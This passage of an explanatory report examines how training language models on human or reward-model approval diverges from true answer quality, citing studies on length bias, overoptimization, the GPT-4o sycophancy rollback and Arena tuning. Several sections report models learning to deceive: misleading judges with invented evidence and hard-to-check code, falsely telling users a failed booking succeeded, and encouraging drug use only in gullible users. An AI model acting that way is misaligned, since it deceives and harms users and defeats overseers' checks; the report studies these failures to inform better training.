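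Some of the published edits change more than one thing. To test whether offering to clarify a question raises the score, the editor of an answer about waves replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with "Do you mean water waves, sound waves, seismic waves, or another type?" The score rose from −4.16 to −1.69, but removing the irrelevant question could account for some of the gain.

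The researchers also used the explainer to find six habits that they considered superficial, added these to losing answers, and retrained three reward models on the altered data. FsfairX's accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so about 60% of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the habits. Across the three models, this share ranged from 60% to 71%.

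One of the six habits is giving a precise range of uncertainty. In the paper's example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from a model that averages 70% and varies by about two points between runs. The edited answer adds a made-up "80–90% confidence", which deserves a penalty. But an answer of "68% to 72%" would be better than 70% alone, and a reward model trained to penalise such ranges might score it lower. Someone has to judge separately which ranges are helpful, because the score edits cannot show that.

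### Training a model to ignore a behaviour

A causal reward model is meant to score only the features that make an answer better, not those that merely accompany them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes a way to do this without a list of features to ignore. The method splits the model's internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from one of them. A second network is trained to predict the votes from the other part, and training alters that part until the network fails. The resulting reward models were less sensitive to length and flattery.

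Calling this procedure "causal" overstates what it can guarantee. Training moves whatever predicts votes into the part that determines the score. If length predicts votes in the data, nothing in the procedure marks it as irrelevant. The method also limits how much information the scoring part can hold, but this may remove weak predictors that are real causes and keep strong ones that are coincidental.

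Other methods start from features that a person has declared irrelevant. For *DynaCF*, the researchers prepared plainer versions of the winning answers before training. During training, they repeatedly measured how far the reward model's preference moved when a plainer version replaced the original. Pairs where it moved a lot then counted for less:

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The sensitivity is the average change in the winner's lead, plus a penalty whenever the rewrite makes the winner lose. On test pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Guessing would give 50%, so the smaller model no longer favoured the more attractive style on these pairs, but it still did no better than chance at picking the better answer.

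Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties to DPO training. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant trait, and each answer is equally likely to get the winner's label. The average loss on a tie is

loss = −½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

where m is the difference in the reward that the model implicitly assigns to the two answers. The loss is lowest when m is zero, so training pushes the model towards indifference. A tie that already has an m of zero teaches nothing. The researchers therefore choose the ties with the largest m in either direction, which they can calculate without any further training.

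In one experiment, a small Llama model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mainly determined which was better, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, were merely correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers reversed that correlation in the test. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. In another task, the safer answer was always better but usually had more emoji in training and fewer in the test. The model chose correctly 68.4% of the time with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

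Moya and colleagues designed both tasks, so they knew which details were irrelevant. With real answers, a developer has to judge whether two versions are equally good. If the developer treats a numbered list and a paragraph as a tie, the model will learn to treat the two formats as interchangeable, even when the user needs to follow instructions step by step.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct a trained reward model without retraining it. They find neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question, and set those neurons, less than 2% of the total, to their median values. In their example, the reward model FsfairX at first scored a plain, correct answer about autumn colours slightly lower than an attractively formatted one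 that attributed the colours to an invented hormone. After the correction, the correct answer scored higher.

The average benefit was much smaller than in the example. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, the accuracy of FsfairX rose from 77.9% to 78.0%. Simply subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer. Chatbots trained with the corrected scores won more comparisons in most cases, but the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which strongly favoured bold text in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Fixing a neuron does intervene on the reward model, but the researchers chose the neurons by correlation, so some may also carry useful information.

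### Effect on approval and effect on quality

All these experiments change an answer and observe a score or a choice. They show what causes approval. Finding the effect on quality means measuring the same pairs again with something other than the evaluator's approval:

effect on quality = E[Q(x, y₁) − Q(x, y₀)]

Q could be whether the answer is correct, whether a reader who receives that version finishes the task, or whether the user still has the problem a week later. A behaviour may affect approval, quality, both or neither:

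| Behaviour | Effect on approval | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with "No—cattle cannot fly" in a muddled answer that gives cattle wings | Score rises from 0.30 to 3.03 | The reader gets a clear, correct answer |
| Showing the steps of a wrong solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 | Removing the steps lowers the score by 3.59 | None: the answer is v = 24 with or without them, and should be −1 |
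| Correcting a tax deadline that the evaluator has no way to check | None | The user files on time |
| Beginning a film review with a vowel | About zero | None |

The cattle and algebra examples come from He and colleagues, and the vowel from Reber and colleagues. The tax deadline is hypothetical.

An experiment that measures only approval gives the same kind of result for the sentence about cattle as for the algebra steps, so a developer would train the model towards both. It also gives the same result for the tax deadline as for the vowel, so the developer would ignore both, even though correcting the deadline matters more to the user than anything else in the table. Better rewriting would not fix this, because the missing information is about deadlines, not the evaluator.

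A behaviour can also have different effects on different questions. Showing the steps lets a student learn the method from a correct solution and helps a careful reader find the mistake in a wrong one. The steps above are useless only to someone who wants the value of v and trusts the solution because of its layout. Developers therefore need to measure quality on the kinds of question their users ask, and judge it by what those users need the answers for.

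Some behaviours, such as warning a user that their plan has a serious flaw, can also improve a response while lowering approval. A developer who sees only the fall in approval would train the model to stop giving such warnings.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Economists and computer scientists have encountered this problem in decisions about people. Suppose a software company hires applicants who have contributed to many open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. The extra contributions make them more skilled if contributing improves programming ability, but only make them look better if good programmers merely tend to contribute. Past records can show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

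Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a decision rule f produces as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before]

where Y is the quality that the rule is supposed to select for, such as programming skill. A rule with a positive I(f) encourages improvement, and any other rule encourages gaming. They prove that designing rules with a positive I(f) is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which.

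The proof assumes a machine that, given any such problem, either produces a rule that causes improvement or reports that none exists. This machine could determine which of two directly linked variables, such as contributions and skill, causes the other. It would be given the problem of improving skill when people can change only their contributions. If it produced a rule, contributions must cause skill. If it reported that no rule exists, skill must cause contributions, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every link. Observational data alone can't reveal all these directions in general, so no method that uses only such data can solve every problem the machine could.

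The result assumes that some change to a cause can improve its effect on average. Miller and colleagues give an exception in which a cause makes the outcome more variable but never raises its average.

They also show that rewarding something that doesn't cause quality can still improve quality. Suppose studying causes knowledge, and knowledge causes high exam marks. Marks don't cause knowledge, but rewarding marks will still increase knowledge if studying is the easiest way to raise them. If copying is easier, students will copy instead.

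Training a chatbot tends to favour the easiest changes, as applicants do, although the chatbot doesn't weigh up the effort involved. A model can add headings to any answer, right or wrong, so rewarding a clear layout may not improve its reasoning. It could if the model had to work out the answer to produce a clear layout. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) proposes a way to learn decision rules when some of the changes people make affect the true outcome and others affect only appearances.

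### What a partial experiment can settle

The theorem doesn't make the task hopeless, even though nobody knows all the causes of a good answer. Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se". The results show that a developer can't avoid the causal question, and experiments can answer it. To decide whether to train for worked examples, a developer only needs to know how adding them affects approval and quality.

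Even a small experiment can show whether a behaviour has a large effect on approval, which an importance ranking can't. In the earlier example, formatting had 18% of the importance but no effect on approval. If a developer added formatting to 400 answers and evaluators compared each with its original, the formatted version would win about half the time, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out a large effect.

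Quality usually takes more work to measure than approval. With 200 readers for each version, the margin of error on the difference in task completion rates could be as much as ten percentage points. A developer can't test quality this way for every behaviour on a list, so it makes sense to test only those that raise approval, plus a few that experts believe are useful even though evaluators don't reward them. Correctness is easier to test where software can check the answers.

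A partial experiment can still mislead, because a behaviour's effect can depend on the rest of the answer. One bold phrase may help a reader when the rest is plain, but not when half of it is already bold. The effect can also change as the model learns. *DynaCF* reports that accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below the 41.3% of ordinary training, when sensitivity was measured only once, before training, and the resulting weights were kept throughout. Measuring it repeatedly during training raised accuracy to 50.0%. A developer who tests a behaviour before training towards it should therefore test it again on the trained model's answers.

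## What happened when models were trained for approval

Training tends to favour the easiest changes, even when harder ones would win more approval. Economists predicted something similar much earlier for workers on incentive pay.

### Why cheap behaviours get the effort

Suppose a reward model scores answers like this:

score = 0.8 × substance + 0.2 × formatting

One more unit of substance takes 8 units of effort, and one more unit of formatting takes 1. A unit of effort therefore adds 0.8 / 8 = 0.10 points through substance and 0.2 / 1 = 0.20 points through formatting. All the effort goes to formatting, although its weight is only a quarter of substance's. A ranking by importance would put substance first and would not show this, because it leaves out effort.

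RLHF and DPO both penalise drift from the starting model, and the penalty can be smaller for a change in style than for an equal rise in correct answers. Suppose the starting model uses bold in 50% of its answers and solves a type of problem 1% of the time. Raising the use of bold to 99% causes a drift of 0.64, measured by KL divergence. Raising correct solutions to 50%, also a rise of 49 points, causes a drift of 1.61. Reinforcement learning must also sample a correct solution before it can make one more likely, and at the start only 1% of attempts are correct.

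Diminishing returns soften the effect. If the score depends on the square roots of substance and formatting, each further unit adds less than the one before, and the best plan is to divide effort so that a little more would raise the score equally in either. The effort for each is then proportional to its squared weight divided by the effort needed per unit, which is 0.64 / 8 = 0.08 for substance and 0.04 / 1 = 0.04 for formatting. Substance gets two thirds of the effort instead of none. Formatting probably does have diminishing returns, since a model that already bolds every key phrase can gain little from more bold.

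Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort so that every task brings the same return, which means a bonus for one task draws effort away from tasks that earn nothing. For example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. If careful work is essential, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that builders take some care without a bonus.

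The model also covers cases where work on one task helps with another. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider scores that leave something out altogether. In their example, a website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, and the designers optimise only revenue and engagement:

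| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Halfway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the total benefit rises and then falls below where it started. At first the site gains a lot of revenue for a small loss of diversity, but the revenue gains shrink as the diversity losses grow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under conditions like these, optimising any fixed, incomplete score eventually leaves people worse off, provided that something the score omits can fall far enough. The same diminishing returns that protect substance when the score includes it therefore produce this reversal when the score omits something important.

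The proposed remedy is to keep changing the score so that it always covers whatever currently matters most. This works in the theoretical model if the people in charge know what matters most, and if the system sacrifices other things only when it gains something in return.

### Longer answers

Length is a good test of these ideas because a model can lengthen almost any answer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, they grouped answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also repeated the training with the reward model replaced by a formula that scored answers only on length, with the highest score at a chosen target.

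| | WebGPT (human choices) | Stack (upvotes) | RLCD (synthetic preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, usual reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the reward gained in training came from writing longer answers, and only 2% came from other changes. The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the starting model's. For a version trained with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, whose answers stayed shorter, the figure was 15%.

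Models trained only for length won about as many comparisons as models trained with the learned reward model. The judges were language models standing in for people and may have preferred longer answers, but the training must also have changed something besides length. When Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training but won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. They suggest that the drift penalty discouraged padding and repetition during training, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate of length-only training fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

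The extra length did not always make judges prefer an answer. Rescaling the rewards during training on WebGPT shortened answers from an average of 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers earned much less reward. They still won 49% of comparisons with the longer answers, so the reward model had been giving higher rewards for about 100 tokens that the judges hardly valued. The same change worked less well on the other two datasets, where the win rate against ordinary training was 46% and 41%.

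### When the score rises and quality falls

*A Long Way to Go* compares models before and after training. Gao and colleagues followed what happened in between, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. The formula given earlier describes picking the best of many answers. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve:

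R = d(α − β log d)

As before, d is the square root of the drift, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), after which more training lowers the gold score while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-many formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. The drift penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping training early.

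Random error alone may not explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

If the true score and the noise have equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy has a true score only one point above average, on average. Even so, the true score never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had some other form or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. For example, if a reward model consistently overrated long answers, training would produce more of the answers it overrates.

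Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization with a separate reward model also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's choices replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Researchers disagree about whether too much training on a flawed score always makes a model worse in the end. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that it does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) replies that it need not. If a score gives every answer exactly one point too many, it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The paper cites work by Khalaf and others in which the true score can also rise steadily,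 fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The reply is right about flawed scores in general, but whether a particular score is safe depends on whether its errors favour answers that training can easily produce.

A model can earn a much higher reward with almost no improvement in correctness. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate measure of correctness stayed near zero. Over the second half of training, the surface reward averaged 1.02 and the correctness score 0.03. The researchers designed the reward to be superficial, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary reward models are this bad.

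Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on a larger scale to find out how much more preference data helps. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain in true reward can be no greater than roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

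where σ is the spread in true quality between answers, K is the permitted drift, M is the number of comparisons, and p reflects how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. If p is 1 and drift is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 41%. The permitted drift should grow just as slowly. Twice as much data justifies an increase in K of about 0.7, and going much further risks overoptimisation.

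The best gold scores in the experiments rose with the square root of log M, as predicted, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M itself fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a chatbot, and no people judged the results.

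### Judges who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human judges to evaluate a model's work on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known correct results, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

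The researchers trained small language models on three scores. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and another from Arena's votes. For programming, the score was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because the judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This score's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's judgements and another's.

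The researchers then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program. The readers had 3 minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the programmers had 10 minutes and could run the code. Everyone earned more for correct decisions, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
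|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it. After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

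The judges were no less careful with the trained model. The programmers spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. But its code was tangled and hard to read, so they had to rely on those tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the judge's first test. On the reading task, the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence.

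Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more correct, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The fault therefore lay in the scores, not in reinforcement learning itself. The problem is fairly simple to address in the programming task. A score based on two easy tests trains a model to pass easy tests, and developers can use harder ones. Long arguments about a text are more difficult to score, because developers have no equivalent of a full test suite for most of the questions people ask.

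The readers did not have time to read the whole passage, and their error rates were already above 40% before the model was trained for approval. Judges given an hour might have been fooled less often, but many chatbot users spend less than three minutes checking an answer.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a company tuning a model for votes is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the blogger Willison first attributed this rank to the downloadable model, then added a correction when he realised that the experimental version was a different model.

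Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, although The Decoder cautions that score gaps between models are often small.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that it was changing its policies and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise adds that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental".

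The two ranks show that a company can make one version of a model far more popular than another released under almost the same name. They don't show that the popular version gave worse answers. Meta did not release that version, so outsiders couldn't test its knowledge or reasoning, and they don't know exactly how its training differed. The clearer problem is that anyone who chose Llama 4 Maverick because of the higher rank downloaded a different model from the one that earned it.

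### Choosing the best of 27 and training on Arena data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to the release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, even without further training. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high, which corresponds to a 53% win rate against an equally good model. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants.

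The researchers also tested whether training on Arena's data helps a model do well on Arena-style questions. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena questions with those of Llama 3.1 8B. As an independent measure, the researchers used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

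| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that models can overfit to Arena. Some of the gain could come from repeated questions, since 7.3% of Arena's December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January.

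The flat MMLU score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few thousand steps of fine-tuning rarely add much knowledge, and the researchers used only 1,300. A model could get better at explaining, following instructions or writing code for Arena's users without doing better on multiple-choice questions. The drop was also larger with 30% Arena data than with 70%, so more Arena data did not steadily reduce knowledge. The experiment shows that Arena's data is valuable to a company that wants a high rank, but it doesn't establish whether the answers improved. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained of receiving less data than its larger rivals.

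GPT-4o's verdicts are also an uncertain guide to quality. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested a smaller version of the same judge by damaging a model's answers. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the factual change affected one statement and the sarcasm affected every sentence. But acting on the false statement could harm a reader more than reading a sarcastic answer would.

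Feuer and colleagues asked four judges to rate answers overall and on style, correctness and other qualities. The overall ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the style ratings and 0.88 with the correctness ratings. This could mean that style determines the overall rating, as the researchers conclude, or it could be a halo effect, in which the judges' overall impression of an answer influences how they rate its style.

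### When preference training improved ability

Training on preferences has also made models better at tasks that software can check. DPO on Dolci, for example, improved reasoning. But the Qwen team's benchmark scores fell after DPO, so the method doesn't guarantee either result. Improvements depend on how often the preferred answer is also the better one.

Human votes also carry some information about ability. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models. Chatbot Arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. An AI judge's ranking on Arena's difficult questions had lower correlations, 0.40 and 0.51. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.68 runs from about zero to 0.94, but the French votes gave a similar figure across many more models. These correlations describe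 differences between existing models, however, and don't measure the effect of training. A company can move up the ranking by building a more capable model, and votes may reflect ability until companies find an easier way to win them.

Feuer and colleagues also analysed publicly available training methods and found that the earlier stage of post-training, when a model learns from example answers, had a large effect on knowledge, safety and instruction-following. The amount and variety of the examples mattered most. Developers seeking those abilities may therefore gain more from better examples than from another round of preference training.

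A reward model that tracks correctness more closely should also help. In the example at the start of this section, raising the weight on substance from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowering the weight on formatting to 0.1 shifts all the effort to substance, because a unit of effort now adds 0.9 / 8 = 0.11 points through substance and 0.10 through formatting. With diminishing returns the change is less abrupt, and substance's share of the effort rises from 67% to 91%. Reducing the effort needed to improve substance would have the same effect. For example, a model that has practised similar problems starts out solving more of them, so training has more correct solutions to reinforce.

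Developers can check for this before they train a chatbot. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues test reward models on 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena and on 2,555 prompts that each have 32 answers of known correctness. They also compare the results with how well chatbots trained on those reward models perform. With 32 answers per prompt, a developer can see whether the answer the reward model scores highest is correct. This is closer to what happens in training than a choice between two answers.

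## User ratings as a reward: the GPT-4o update and feedback loops

Users of a popular chatbot rate its answers by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, and the company can turn those clicks into a reward without paying people to compare answers. OpenAI used such a reward in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it withdrew the new version within days.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which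 had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user lowers an answer's main reward by 0.3 points and raises its user-rating reward by 0.5 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, agreement lowers the total reward by 0.06 points. If memory makes the agreement more personal, so that it raises the user-rating reward by 0.8 points instead, agreement raises the total by 0.03 points. Training then makes agreement more common, which would not have happened with only the user-rating reward or only memory.

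OpenAI doesn't give the real weights or report training a version without the new reward, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The user ratings are therefore a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI's account doesn't prove that they caused it.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

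### Why the checks before release missed it

| Check | Result | Why it could miss sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | It measured ratings, preferences and usage, which agreement can raise |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | They weren't asked to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |

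An A/B test gives different users different versions, so it can show how a change affects approval. OpenAI's test may have correctly shown that users approved of the new version. But the new reward was also based on users' approval, so the test measured the same thing that training had just optimised. Walmart had a separate measure, its sales figures, which conflicted with its satisfaction scores. OpenAI also looked at usage, but people may use a chatbot more when it flatters them.

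The first account adds that OpenAI focused on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may click thumbs up because they enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, and the rating stays positive even if they lose money on the plan months later.

OpenAI put the users' response ahead of the testers' unease when it released the update, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Without that figure, it is hard to know how much weight a vague objection deserves.

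After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. Early trials gather more user opinions, so without other checks they could also miss sycophancy.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may not be enough. The researchers work mostly at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash. They trained a model to predict what users would do after a reply, such as agree, complain, gain an insight or come back another day, and used its predictions to choose replies in simulated conversations.

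When Zhu and colleagues chose replies only to make users agree, they achieved more than 90% of the gain in predicted return visits that they got from their full mix of signals. But when they optimised for agreement and similar reactions, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. The researchers attribute the drop in distress to users disclosing less, not to their feeling better. A developer who judged the chatbot by return visits would have missed these changes. The evidence depends on how realistic the simulation is. Where both the simulation and a live experiment showed a significant change in return visits, they agreed on its direction 86% of the time.

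### Hearts and goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta published a more detailed experiment with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages.

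| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. The versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye.

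In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye, so the ending is a confounder. Training still reinforced saying goodbye, and the chatbot began to say it to people who hadn't finished talking.

The reward model was good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta had not trained for hearts, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would get more of them, so the problem was the loss of quality, not the reward model's predictions.

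Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Training the model to please this very small and probably unrepresentative group lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. Han and colleagues preferred the version with the lower weight and suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. That could stop needless goodbyes while still allowing a warm reply to someone who is leaving.

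### Training on users who can be misled

If some users reward harmful answers, a model can learn behaviour much worse than unwanted goodbyes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In each of several rounds, a small Llama model talked to these users and then learned from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

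In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

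In another task, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made 2% of these users gullible and willing to reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users would also have hidden most of the harm.

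Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. A developer who relied on those tests could think the problem had gone away.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. In real training, a model might also be less likely to learn to find these users, because the reward for pleasing 2% of users could be lost among stronger signals.

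### How a behaviour passes from one model to the next

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update before its answers could do much to shape later models. In a feedback loop, training makes a rewarded behaviour more common in a model's answers, and the developer then uses those answers in new comparisons or as examples for the next model to imitate. The next model starts out with more of the behaviour, and the next reward model learns from answers that already contain it.

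OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Many of the mentions came from "Nerdy", a setting with instructions to be playful. By GPT-5.4, this setting accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its answers averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other answers.

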